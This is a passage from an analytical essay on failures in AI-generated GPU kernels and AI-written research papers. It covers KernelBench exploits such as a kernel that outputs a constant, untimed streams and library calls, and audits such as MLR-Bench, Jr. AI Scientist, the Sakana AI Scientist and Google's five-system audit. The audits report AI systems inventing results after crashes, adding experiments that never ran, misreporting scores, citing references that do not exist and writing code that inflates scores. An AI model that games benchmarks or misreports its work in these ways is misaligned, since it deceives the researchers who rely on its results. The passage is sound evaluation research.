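The 51-fold speedup comes from the task that multiplies each row of a table by one number, for which the PyTorch reference multiplies two full tables. The kernel scales the rows directly, and anyone who needs the operation could use it. But CUDA-L1's one-line PyTorch replacement would probably give most of the same gain, because it and the kernel both have to read the table and write an equally large answer. The 51-fold figure is misleading because it mostly measures the inefficiency of the reference.

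The benchmark also tests this task at only one size, which hides a bug in the printed kernel. The kernel processes columns in blocks of 128. When a block extends past the edge of the table, the code replaces the unwanted values with zeros but still writes those zeros to memory. In a table with 100 columns, the 28 surplus zeros from one row land on the first 28 entries of the next row, because the rows are adjacent in memory. They destroy the correct values there if their thread writes last. The zeros from the last row land outside the table. The kernel's method is sound, and these errors don't occur if the number of columns is a multiple of 128 and the number of rows is a multiple of 8. Lange and colleagues list only the wasteful baseline as the task's problem.

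The kernel with the 124-fold speedup exploits a different weakness. The correct output of its task is the same for every input. The task applies a 3D transposed convolution, which spreads each input value over a neighbourhood of a larger volume, and then averages across channels, leaving one value at each position. It then adds a constant, takes a softmax across the channels, applies tanh and multiplies by a fixed factor. A softmax divides the exponential of each number in a list by the sum of all the exponentials, giving positive shares that add up to 1. With only one number x in the list, the result is eˣ/eˣ = 1, so the output at every position is tanh(1), about 0.76, times the fixed factor.

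The kernel writes that constant, and a comment in its code gives the reason, which is that a softmax over a single value is always 1. The source code contains loops for the full convolution and the average, but the kernel never uses their result. The compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the GPU, probably deletes these loops, since running them would be slow and the kernel takes less than a hundredth of the reference's time. Someone skimming the code could easily believe that it performs the convolution.

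This kernel's output is right, so no correctness test can reject it on ordinary inputs. It is an exploit because the task was supposed to measure how fast a model can make a convolution and the steps after it, and the kernel makes none of them faster. The shortcut could be defended as good algebra, and CUDA-L1 counts algebraic simplification among the techniques it discovered. But it would give wrong answers if the softmax covered two channels, whereas multiplying rows directly is a good method for a table of any size.

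### Deciding which tasks to remove

METR had already filtered KernelBench for its February 2025 results and reported removing 45 tasks. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab counts 43 removed from the three levels and summarises the reasons.

Some KernelBench tasks had answers too close to zero. One applies a softmax to rows of 16,384 random numbers. The outputs in each row add up to 1, so they average 0.00006, and a kernel that writes only zeros passes if the harness tolerates errors of 0.01. METR also removed tasks whose answers barely changed with the random input or were uniform along some axis. Other tasks reduced to a constant, such as the average of a softmax, which for n numbers is always 1/n. The rest used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, and carried values over from one run to the next.

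Lange and colleagues based their filter on METR's. They measured whether a task's outputs stayed between −0.01 and 0.01, varied by less than 0.01 across random seeds, or were too uniform, and whether changing the input had any real effect. These measurements account for only 26 of the 88 exclusions. The other 62 tasks were excluded only because Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model, judged their baselines inefficient or found redundant steps.

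That makes the 1.49 average less certain than it looks. The row-scaling task clearly belongs among the 62, but so does a task that multiplies matrices, adds a number to each result and applies ReLU, one of the most common sequences in neural networks. PyTorch's default mode runs such steps separately and stores the intermediate results in memory, so a kernel that combines them saves users time. Excluding such tasks removes legitimate gains along with false ones, so the true average for useful improvements could be above 1.49, although nothing suggests it was near 3.13.

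The Stanford lab repaired tasks where it could and replaced a task only if it found no way to fix it. It kept some operations that METR had flagged, because they occur in ordinary use or test an unusual case. Its revision reorders sequences in which a softmax followed an average and produced only ones, as in Sakana's example with the 124-fold speedup. It also gives the recurrent networks their stored values as explicit inputs. Scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable, but a repaired task can still test the operation its designers intended.

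The lab also added a way to draw test inputs from several distributions, including some that produce only positive numbers or more extreme values. Users have to switch this on, because the default is still the standard normal distribution, which mostly gives numbers between −3 and 3. More varied numbers can expose a kernel that relies on a narrow range of values, but not the bug in the row-scaling kernel, which shows up only when the test uses a different table size.

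### Comparing a speedup with the hardware's limit

Without reading a kernel's code, a person can calculate the shortest time a GPU could take to do the work. The Stanford lab gives the example of an H100 multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices in BF16, a format that uses two bytes per number.

Each of the 4096² entries in the answer requires 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 137 billion operations (2 × 4096³). The H100's specified peak for this format is about 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. The GPU also has to read two matrices and write one, about 96 megabytes, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. Arithmetic and memory transfers can overlap, so the minimum total time is the larger of the two, 0.138 milliseconds. If the harness reports a shorter time, either the kernel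 hasn't done the whole calculation or the clock is wrong.

Dividing the baseline's time by this minimum gives the largest possible speedup:

largest speedup = baseline time / 0.138 milliseconds

A baseline of 0.2 milliseconds can be sped up by a factor of at most 1.45. A speedup of 18 would require a baseline of at least 2.5 milliseconds, and a speedup of 150 would require almost 21. A baseline that already runs at 70% of the GPU's peak rate can be sped up by a factor of at most 1/0.7, or 1.43.

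The same reasoning casts doubt on CUDA-L1's early results. A valid 449-fold speedup would mean that PyTorch had run the task at no more than 0.22% of the speed the GPU could achieve, and the 1,001-fold speedup on an H100 would mean no more than 0.1%. That could happen with a tiny task or a very inefficient reference implementation, but such a large speedup on a whole neural network should have prompted someone to check the code and the timing before publication.

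The test catches some of the four common exploits the lab lists better than others. A kernel that does nothing and returns PyTorch's leftover answer will usually finish in far less than the minimum time. So will a kernel that does all its work in an untimed stream, provided the task is long enough. In the other two exploits, the program calls an existing library instead of a new kernel, or contains a new kernel that it never runs. The library does the work in both cases, so the program can take a realistic time, and comparing that time with the hardware limit doesn't reveal that the model failed to write a useful kernel.

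Smaller timing errors can also stay within the limit. Suppose a baseline takes 0.40 milliseconds and a candidate takes 0.36, a speedup of 1.11. If the candidate moves half of its work to an untimed stream, the measured time falls to 0.18 milliseconds and the apparent speedup doubles to 2.2. The limit for this baseline is 0.40/0.138 = 2.9, so the false result passes. A slower baseline raises the limit, so larger false speedups can pass.

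The calculation also requires a person to decide what work the task needs. In the row-scaling task with a 4096 × 4096 table in BF16, the PyTorch reference performs a full matrix multiplication, which would suggest a minimum of 0.138 milliseconds. But a direct method only has to read one table and a short list of numbers, then write another table. That moves about 67 megabytes, which takes at least 0.020 milliseconds. If someone had based the minimum on the reference's operations, a legitimate kernel that took 0.03 milliseconds would look impossibly fast. The kernel that writes a constant would probably fall below a minimum based on the convolution, but it would pass one based only on the work needed to produce its constant answer.

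The lab describes its estimate as very conservative because it assumes that the GPU works at full capacity throughout and that launching a kernel takes no time. Well-optimised kernels normally take longer, so even a time right at the limit is a reason to investigate. The lab recommends that people carefully inspect any high-scoring kernel, even with its automatic checks, because models have kept finding new exploits after each fix, and the new ones are often harder to detect.

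## Papers whose numbers and methods do not match the code

A kernel's main claim is its speedup, but a research paper contains dozens of numbers, a description of a method, and conclusions based on both. Any of these can be false even if the paper's code runs. Audits of papers by AI research systems have found invented experiments, scores that the submitted code doesn't produce, and algorithms that appear only in the text. Many of these errors only made a paper careless, but some made a small or nonexistent gain look like an advance.

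### From the experiment to the finished text

In an invented example, a system tries to improve an image classifier. It proposes to adjust the learning rate (the size of the steps the classifier takes in training) whenever progress stalls. The existing classifier labels 80.0% of the test images correctly. The first version of the new code crashes. The next version runs, but a bug keeps the learning rate fixed, and the score is 80.1%. In a side experiment, a larger network scores 82.3%. A writing model then turns the proposal, a summary of the runs and perhaps the code into a paper, which can go wrong in several ways:

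- After the crash, the coding model fills the results file with a plausible number, say 84%, and every later stage treats it as a measurement.
- The writing model takes 82.3% from the summary and presents it as the main result, although the submitted code scores 80.1%.
- The paper describes a learning rate that adjusts itself, because the proposal does.
- The paper reports 80.0% and 80.1% correctly but calls the difference a clear improvement.

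Each error needs a different check. Comparing the paper with the results file reveals the borrowed 82.3%, but the invented 84% matches the file, so someone has to run the code again to find it. Finding the false description of the learning rate requires comparing the text with the program. None of these checks catches the exaggerated improvement, because the numbers behind it are right, but comparing the conclusion with those numbers does. A reviewer who reads only the PDF can make only that last comparison.

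### Results of experiments that never ran

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) traced invented results to failed runs. They collected 201 research topics from workshops at three large machine-learning conferences and picked ten for experiments. Claude Code, a coding program running the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received a research proposal for each topic, then wrote and ran the code. In eight of the ten tasks, its reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data.

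The logs show that after the code stopped with an error or a library it needed was missing, Claude Code wrote numbers that looked like results instead of reporting the failure. It did this even when instructed not to make up results. Chen and colleagues suspect that the program has learned to favour output that looks complete, but they didn't test this.

Access to the code made problems much easier to notice. Ten experienced conference reviewers, who mostly read the papers, spotted some implausible results, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling that should have been near 0.5. Two language-model judges that could also read the code and logs found more. Across the three models that wrote complete papers, the language-model judges' scores averaged 7.6 out of 10 for clarity but 3.73 for soundness. The human reviewers' scores averaged 4.42 for soundness.

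The eight-in-ten figure comes from the language-model judges. Ten hand-picked tasks are too few to establish a general rate. Even if the tasks were a random sample, the true rate could be between about 44% and 97%. The model also dates from early 2025.

Invented experiments can also enter a paper during revision. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Tokyo system that takes a published paper and its code, tries to improve on the method, and writes up the result. The writing model then revises its drafts in response to an automated reviewer. When the reviewer flagged a lack of thorough ablation studies, the writing model often added studies that the system had never run, and the review score went up.

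To prevent fabrication, the developers told the writing model not to invent data and gave it a structured summary of every experiment with its settings and results. The summary mattered more, because the model tended to make things up when it had too little real material, even when told not to. The developers then compared three unedited papers with the code and results, and found that two still described secondary experiments that never took place. The invented experiments were in the analysis sections, where a reader is less likely to question them than in the main results.

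Choosing AI-written papers by review score can favor those with more fabricated content. In a test by Miyai and colleagues, an AI system wrote six papers for each of three published methods. For each method, a developer who knew it well checked the six papers against the code and selected one. For one method, the selected paper had a review score of 6, while others scored 6.25 and 6.50. Miyai and colleagues found more invented numbers and claims in the higher-scoring papers.

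### Wrong numbers in the first AI Scientist's papers

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (February 2025), Beel, Kan and Baumgart audited the 2024 version of The AI Scientist by running it. They asked it to make recommendation algorithms use less energy. This version needs a starting program, so an undergraduate on the team wrote one that trains FunkSVD, a simple recommendation algorithm, to predict ratings in MovieLens-100k, a standard collection of 100,000 film ratings. The team supplied two ideas, and the system generated ten more using the May 2024 release of GPT-4o.

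Coding errors kept five of the 12 ideas from running, often because the coding model kept alternating between faulty versions. The other seven became manuscripts of six to eight pages, each costing about $6 in model fees. Four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers, including settings and performance figures. Structural faults were just as common, and one manuscript still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here" instead of conclusions.

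One manuscript presented a training algorithm as energy-efficient because it lowered prediction error and cut training time from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use rose. Neither prediction error nor training time measures energy, which is average power multiplied by time. The new version would use as much energy as the old one if it drew just 0.9% more power (116/115 ≈ 1.009), which the higher memory use might cause.

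The difference could also be chance. If, for example, a program's training time varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of 2 × √(2/n) seconds. Each version would then need 32 runs for a one-second difference to be twice its standard error. The system's manuscripts gave no confidence intervals or significance tests, and this one didn't discuss whether a saving of one second was meaningful.

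Beel and colleagues also make a weaker objection, that an algorithm designed to save energy should become less accurate. Stopping training early, for example, saves time and can improve predictions on new data, because it prevents the algorithm from fitting the training data too closely. The claim fails because the time saving is small and the algorithm uses more memory, whether or not the better accuracy was real. Checking 116 and 115 against the log wouldn't expose this problem, because the claim would fail even if both numbers matched.

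Another experiment tested e-fold, an energy-saving variant of cross-validation. Cross-validation estimates an algorithm's accuracy by splitting the data into k parts and training k times, each time testing on the part left out. E-fold saves energy by using fewer parts. The system planned to try two, three, four and five parts, but its code always used two. It also failed to rerun the ordinary method for comparison. E-fold appeared to perform better, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the variant can only save energy. The coding model had up to five passes at the program, but the program's length stayed exactly the same after the first.

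The AI Scientist's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, so none passed every built-in check. But its main reasons were ones such as the use of a single small dataset, which came from the program the auditors had supplied. It missed every serious fault the auditors had found. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that conference reviewers had accepted, so its rejection gives little information about any one paper.

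The audit covers one dataset, one starting program and one field of research. Sakana has since replaced the system with the version that Yamada and colleagues describe, so the four-in-seven figure applies to a 2024 system running on a 2024 model.

### Scores that the submitted code does not reproduce

Meng and colleagues at Google took their 75 papers from five newer systems: the second version of The AI Scientist, AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist, AI-Researcher and Google's own ScientistOne, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The systems worked on five computer engineering problems, such as finding the cheapest routes for copying data between cloud providers (Cloudcast) and dividing language models among GPUs (Prism). Each problem has a fixed evaluator that scores the programs submitted to it. Every system attempted each problem three times, producing 15 papers per system.

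The auditors then ran four checks on each system's papers:

1. They reran the submitted program and compared its score with the paper's.
2. Language models judged whether the program broke the rules of its task.
3. A program looked up every reference in academic databases.
4. Language models compared the paper's description of its method with the code.

| System | Scores reproduced | Programs breaking the rules | Invented references | Methods matching the code |
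| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Scientist, second version | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15* | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15* |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

\* Meng and colleagues advise leaving these two figures out of comparisons between systems.

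A score counted as reproduced if it came within 1% of the paper's, or within a wider margin if the evaluator's results varied from run to run. The check covered 12 papers per system, excluding those on one problem whose scores depend on hardware speed. The AI Scientist and AutoResearchClaw had the lowest reproduction rate, at 42%.

The AI Scientist picks its final program from the early stages of its search, but its writing model receives summaries of all four stages, including the ablations. In four papers, the writing model reported an ablation's score as the final program's. In one of them, on Prism, the final program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which was a real score from a different program. Human experts had reached 21.89, so the error turned a 4% improvement over them into a 16% one.

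Other failures are weaker evidence against the papers. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed when the auditors ran them separately, because they needed helper files that the system hadn't submitted. The system had also used a modified evaluator for Cloudcast, and some of its other scores differed by 2% to 3% when rerun because the evaluator for transaction scheduling (choosing the order in which a database carries out its operations) is partly random. Two of The AI Scientist's programs tuned themselves only if a certain setting was absent, and the auditors' rerun had it switched on, so they skipped the tuning. One of them scored 26.26 with tuning and 22.34 without. The papers' numbers may well have been right when they were written. The 42% therefore measures how often an outsider could confirm a score from what the system had submitted, and the share of honestly reported scores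 was probably higher.

The table's figure of 11 of 12 for DeepScientist may be slightly too high. It allows for only one failure, but the audit's appendix lists two faulty Cloudcast papers from that system. One misreported a result, and the other's results section was missing from the PDF.

AutoResearchClaw wrote a paper about arranging the data in a table so that a language model can reuse earlier computations. The paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a task scored from 0 to 1. The system had calculated an internal quantity, a sum of squared lengths, and presented it as the score. The paper defined its own evaluation, compared the result with a baseline of 1,537,927.99, a gain of only 0.005%, and drew conclusions that fitted those numbers. A reader who didn't know the official scale would have found no contradiction.

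### Methods that the program does not contain

Among the four systems Google didn't build, the share of papers whose method matched the code ranged from 20% for AutoResearchClaw to 80% for AI-Researcher. The language-model judges counted a mismatch only if the paper described a fundamentally different algorithm, not for ordinary simplifications.

One AutoResearchClaw paper describes STAR, a transaction scheduling method that encodes conflicts between transactions as bits and evaluates each schedule with a fast approximate formula. The paper's code instead tracks conflicts with ordinary Python sets and runs the full simulator at every step. The code does outperform human experts, with an average score of 3,214 when the auditors ran it, 18% above the experts' 2,725 but below the 3,311 reported in the paper. But anyone who built STAR from the paper would be testing a method that the system had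 never tried.

AutoResearchClaw's design makes mismatches between paper and code likely. It writes the code and the paper in separate phases, and the writing model works from records about the experiments without seeing how the program solves the problem. The model has to infer the method from unreliable evidence, such as a proposal or an experiment's name. One paper described a simplified version as the final method and the full version as a rejected alternative, but the code used the full version.

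Meng and colleagues sorted 95 mismatches from 25 papers, leaving out The AI Scientist. In 49, a component that the paper described was missing, incomplete or replaced by something trivial, and in 37 the program used a different type of algorithm. They classify the remaining nine, all from AutoResearchClaw, as deceptive. Four of those nine are hidden switches that make the program run one of several solvers, depending on settings named CONDITION and ABLATION. That label seems too harsh for the switches, because researchers often use such settings to run several versions of an experiment from one file, and these may be left over from that. The other five are harder to excuse, because the code was written to raise the score without doing the task.

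Many papers described a learning process that their code didn't contain. A DeepScientist paper described a search over 27 generations guided by a language model, but its program was a fixed procedure for balancing load. In ScientistOne's only mismatch, the paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with a search guided by a language model, but the program was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. The research systems use language models to search for programs, so the models that wrote the papers may have described how the system found the program as if that were how the program worked. Meng and colleagues don't investigate this.

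Giving the writing model the code reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Miyai and colleagues gave their writing model the code and found its descriptions mostly accurate, but one paper still misdescribed its method for detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data. The paper listed three components, including a "multi-scale" analysis that also appears in its title. The code included that analysis only as an option, and the experiment never switched it on. The coding model had up to 50 rounds to change the program to try to beat the original method, and the writing model described an unused piece of the program as part of the method. The abstract also mentions an analysis of skewness, kurtosis and entropy, three measures of a distribution's shape, but none of them appears in the method's formulas.

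The paper's main result didn't depend on these errors. It reported that the new method was slightly better at telling training texts from other texts. The largest improvement was from 68.4% to 70.0%, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. But the paper credited part of that gain to a component that had done nothing.

### Conclusions that go beyond the results

The same paper described a pair of charts as showing "dramatic distributional changes". In a margin note, the developers wrote that the difference wasn't dramatic and was hard to see from the figure alone. Another of their three papers also reported findings that its figures didn't show.

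The developers' instructions may have encouraged the overstatement. In one prompt, the developers asked the model that gives feedback on drafts to make overstated claims more compelling and not to flag them as overstated. In another, they told the writing model to first try presenting a gap as a strength or a deliberate choice when feedback called for an experiment it didn't have. Elsewhere they required accurate reporting, even of negative results. Miyai and colleagues attribute the overstatement to the model's difficulty in interpreting results and don't discuss the effect of these prompts.

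Papers by human researchers contain such errors too, including the Google audit. Meng and colleagues write that all the systems matched or exceeded the human experts on all five problems, but their table of best scores contradicts this. On Cloudcast, where a lower cost is better, the human experts reached 626.24, while The AI Scientist reached 627.11, AutoResearchClaw 690.37 and AI-Researcher 734.28. AutoResearchClaw also scored below the human experts on the table-arranging problem, with 0.6757 against 0.6920. The individual figures may all be correct, in which case checking each one would not have revealed the error.

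### References that do not exist

DeepScientist had the highest rate of invented references, at 21%, followed by AI-Researcher at 9%. Both systems' writing models produced references from memory. DeepScientist's model had instructions and tools to search academic databases, but the logs for all 15 papers show that it never used the tools. Some invented references are easy to recognise, such as a networking study cited in one AI-Researcher paper whose first author was John Doe. Others combine plausible titles with the names of real researchers and conferences.

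AutoResearchClaw's three invented references were the same faulty entry, repeated in three papers. Its human developers had listed a well-known paper under the wrong title in a file of standard references, and the system copied the entry whenever the topic seemed relevant. ScientistOne and The AI Scientist took their references from database searches and had no invented ones.

The check establishes only that a publication exists. Miyai and colleagues found no invented references in their three papers, but they did find real publications cited where they weren't relevant. Their system had read only the abstracts of the papers it added, which often wasn't enough to tell what those papers supported.

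### Google's system in Google's audit

ScientistOne came first or joint first on every check. Google designed it to check its own drafts for the same kinds of error that the audit looks for. Its lead is good evidence that this design reduces those errors, but not that its papers are sound in other ways. Some of the lead could also be due to chance. If ScientistOne and AI-Researcher were equally reliable at describing their methods, a gap at least as large as the one between their scores of 14 and 12 out of 15 would still occur more than half the time.

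The other systems were not built for these five problems, so Google's team had to adapt them. For The AI Scientist, the adaptation caused errors. The team added the evaluator to the starting code, and the system's models copied the pattern to tune their own programs, which the task rules forbid. The team also selected the highest-scoring program from each run, but each run's paper described a program chosen by a language model, and the two differed in all 15 runs. Meng and colleagues therefore exclude The AI Scientist from comparisons of rule-breaking and method descriptions. Among the remaining systems, AutoResearchClaw still has the lowest rate of methods that match the code, at 20%.

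Those two checks also depend on the language-model judges. Human reviewers confirmed every failure in scores, rules and references, but they checked only a sample of the verdicts on methods. Nobody searched systematically for failures that the judges had missed, and some certainly exist. One ScientistOne program rearranged values between columns in the same way as the DeepScientist program that the judges' vote cleared. Only one of five judges objected, so ScientistOne's record also shows zero violations. The judges of rule-breaking cleared all 15 AutoResearchClaw programs, but the judges of methods found score-inflating code in three of them.

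None of these audits applied the same checks to a matching set of papers by human researchers, so they show that the errors are common in these systems' papers, but not how much more common than in ordinary research.

### Careless papers and claimed advances

Google's human reviewers confirmed 22 score errors across all 75 papers. Only three clearly overstated a result by a wide margin. The AI Scientist had taken all three of those scores from its ablations, and they were 11%, 17% and 56% too high. The fourth score it took from its ablations was 4.7% too low.

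A DeepScientist paper on Cloudcast may be another false advance, because it treated a cost as something to maximise. Meng and colleagues give incompatible accounts of the effect. They write in their main text that the baseline looked like the best result when it was the worst, but in their appendix that a result worse than the baseline looked like an improvement. The paper would be a false advance only if the appendix is correct.

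Nine of the errors were gaps of 5% or less, and all nine exaggerated results that were otherwise real. If random variation alone had caused them, each gap would have been as likely to hurt the paper as to help it, and the chance of all nine helping would have been 1 in 512. But a system that runs a noisy test several times and reports the best run will produce this bias without inventing anything.

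Most of the remaining errors did not produce a spurious breakthrough. Two papers gave no usable score. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported 12.74 for a program that scores 26.24, understating a good result, and another reported a score of 0.0 and attributed it to a failed connection to the evaluator.

False descriptions of methods led to claimed advances more often. In 15 of the 60 papers from the systems other than The AI Scientist, the text described a different type of algorithm from the one in the code, so at least part of the technical contribution was fictional even where the score was sound. Across all five systems, 66 of 1,115 references were invented, which showed carelessness but did not create a claimed result.

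The smaller studies allow only rough counts of false advances. Beel and colleagues examined seven manuscripts, at least two of which suggested a false advance (the energy-efficient algorithm and the superior e-fold method), but they didn't sort the other numerical errors by effect. In the Tokyo papers, the experiments that never ran supported secondary points, not the main gains. Chen and colleagues found the most serious kind of error, since their eight tasks had no genuine results behind them, but they don't report how many of the eight led to a claimed improvement.

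Researchers commissioned these papers as tests and nobody announced them as discoveries, so they are failures of the built-in checks rather than spurious breakthroughs in the full sense. Many would probably have been rejected anyway. An automated reviewer that several of the Google researchers had helped to build accepted only nine of the 75 papers, mostly because the others lacked comparisons with published methods or tests on real systems. But the reviewer did not rerun the papers' code, so a paper with a borrowed score and proper comparisons would have had a better chance of acceptance than a paper with accurate results and no comparisons.

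## Experiments that ran as written but do not support the conclusion

A paper can describe its code correctly, report every score as logged, and still reach a false conclusion because its experiment was badly designed. Such a paper could pass all four checks in Google's audit of five systems.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two research systems for four design faults: choosing an easy benchmark, data leakage, misusing a metric, and picking the best run after seeing the test scores. One system was the second version of The AI Scientist, run with a different coding model because the provider had retired the original model. The other was Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that reviews literature, plans and runs experiments, and writes a report.

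The team invented a puzzle because the systems' language models might have reproduced answers to a familiar task from their training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether its correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Because the team wrote the rules, it could set the difficulty and corrupt labels on purpose.

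### Choosing an easy benchmark

An easy benchmark does not support a conclusion that also covers harder cases. Suppose a paper tests two classifiers only on sharp, well-lit photographs. The new one scores 96%, the older one scores 94%, and the paper concludes that the new one is better at recognising objects. On blurred photographs, the new one might score 61% and the older one 70%. The same problem arises when a kernel works only on the inputs in its benchmark.

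Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 versions of the puzzle, from very easy to very hard, and asked it to choose four. The versions had random names and appeared in a new random order each time. The only clue to difficulty was each version's best existing score, which the team made up and set higher for easier versions.

In the 350 of 1,000 research proposals where The AI Scientist named its benchmarks, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without the scores, that share fell to 18%, close to the 20% expected from random choice. Agent Laboratory's choices depended on the order of the list rather than on difficulty. It chose the first four versions in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, while random selection of four would do so about once in 4,845 runs.

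Neither system had tested a method of its own before choosing benchmarks, so neither could have picked them because its method did well on them. High existing scores also make it harder to claim an advance, since a benchmark with a best score of 95% leaves only five points to gain. Still, neither system chose benchmarks that covered the range of difficulty, so its experiments would have given only weak support to a general conclusion.

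### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when test data, or information about them, are used to train or select a model. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of new photographs correctly but has memorised 100 of the 1,000 test photographs because they were also in its training data. It gets those 100 right and 80% of the other 900, for a score of 82%. The score is correct for that test set but overestimates accuracy on new photographs by two percentage points.

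*The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) describes a form of leakage inside language models. A language model learns to predict each piece of a text from the pieces before it. If a bug lets information from later in the text reach earlier positions, prediction becomes easier, and the scores developers use to choose between models improve. The fault shows up only afterward, for instance when the model writes new text and has no later text to draw on. A held-out test that only measures how well the model predicts existing text would miss it.

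To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would then match only 80% or 70% of the labels. A much higher score would suggest that the method had used the test labels.

The team ran each system 20 times and found no case of training on the test labels. But five of The AI Scientist's runs beat the ceiling, and three scored 100%. In these runs the system used only part of the supplied data or generated a new dataset. The perfect scores almost certainly came from new data, since a sizeable sample of the supplied test set would have contained many wrong labels. Some of the resulting papers didn't disclose the change, so readers would have assumed the scores came from the original test.

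Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling once, scoring 71% after testing on only part of the data. Luck could explain the extra point, because in a random sample of 500 items from a set with 30% wrong labels, the share of wrong labels varies with a standard deviation of about 2 points. In another run the system made up its own dataset but scored only 66%. That score was below the ceiling and so did not reveal the substitution, which the team found by inspecting the run. Neither paper mentioned what the system had done.

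### Misusing a metric

A metric is the formula that turns results into a score. Metric misuse means choosing a metric that doesn't measure what the conclusion is about, or reporting only the most flattering of several. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is right 99% of the time but finds none of the cases. Its 99% accuracy is calculated correctly but is no evidence that it can detect the disease.

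Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally reasonable metrics, one giving more weight to items with many different shapes and the other to items with many different colours. They then flipped test labels to lower one of the two scores. In one setting, a simple classifier scored 68.0% on the shape metric and 71.5% on the colour metric. A system that cherry-picks should report only the higher score.

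Each system had 40 runs. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the shape metric was less flattering. It chose the metric while planning, before it had any results. When the colour metric came first, the system reported both metrics in 17 runs and only the shape metric in three. All three were in the setting that favoured the shape metric. This could be cherry-picking, but it would happen by chance about one time in ten.

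The AI Scientist reported both requested metrics in 22 runs and only the shape metric in two. In the other 16, it replaced both with substitutes such as the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) or a measure of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system, but a paper that replaces the requested metric may not answer the user's question.

### Picking the best run after seeing the test scores

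Suppose a research system tries 20 variants of a classifier, and none of them changes its true accuracy of 80%. Each test score differs from 80% by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which is about what a test set of 6,400 photographs would produce. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the best variant is

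80 + 1.87 × 0.5 ≈ 80.9%.

If the system reports only the best of the 20 variants, it appears to have gained 0.9 points. The expected false gain would be 1.25 points with 100 variants and 1.6 with 1,000. Any one variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring a full point above 80%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 37%. A reader who doesn't know about the other 19 would take such a result much too seriously.

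The remedy depends on the source of the noise. If the noise comes from the particular photographs in the test set, the developers can retest the winning variant on photographs that weren't used to choose it. Its luck with the first set doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 80% again.

Noise can also come from training, because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. The winning classifier may then really be slightly better than the others, even on a fresh test set, but not because of the variant's design. To check for this, the developers have to train the variant again with new random seeds, the numbers that determine those random choices. The average of five new runs has an expected value of 80% and a standard deviation of 0.5/√5, or 0.22 points, so another gain of 0.9 would be very unlikely. The average has to exclude the original winning run, because using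 it in place of one of the five new runs would keep about 0.2 points of the false gain.

Running all 20 variants five times and picking the highest average helps less, because the choice still favours lucky variants. It reduces the expected false gain from 0.9 to about 0.4 points.

If the variants' true accuracies also varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the winner would appear to be 1.3 points above the average variant. About half of that lead would be real and would remain on a fresh test.

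Luo and colleagues tested whether test scores influence which experiment a system selects. For each system, they took 20 projects and picked five attempts from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Developers set validation data aside for choosing between versions, so that the test data stay unused until the end. Luo and colleagues then reversed the test scores, giving the best attempt the worst test score and so on, and left the other scores unchanged. A system that chose by training and validation scores would have picked the same attempts as before.

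After the reversal, The AI Scientist picked the attempt with the best training and validation scores 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and the worst attempt 49% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory picked the best attempt 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%, and the worst 10% of the time, up from 1%.

This is the strongest result in the study, because the same attempts appeared in both conditions and only the test scores differed. It doesn't measure how much the fault inflates published results. The puzzle's test set had 10,000 items, so picking the best of five methods that are each 80% accurate would inflate the reported accuracy by only about 0.5 percentage points. A smaller test set or a longer search would inflate it more.

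### Detecting the faults from the paper alone

The four faults are hard to see in a finished paper because most of the evidence is in the steps that led to it. Luo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which had it. The model's accuracy was 51.4%, about chance, when it received only the paper, and rose to 74.0% when it also received the code and logs.

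| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | With logs and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |

These results support the audits of logs and code that Nihar Shah, one of the study's authors, has called for. But the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the team planted them by hand. For leakage, the team describes changing the code and logs but doesn't mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, no reader could have found the leakage in it.

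The audit with logs and code caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers had a given fault, the model would flag 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 sound papers. Only 22% of its warnings would be right, so a person would still have to check each one.

### Gains that a simpler search also finds

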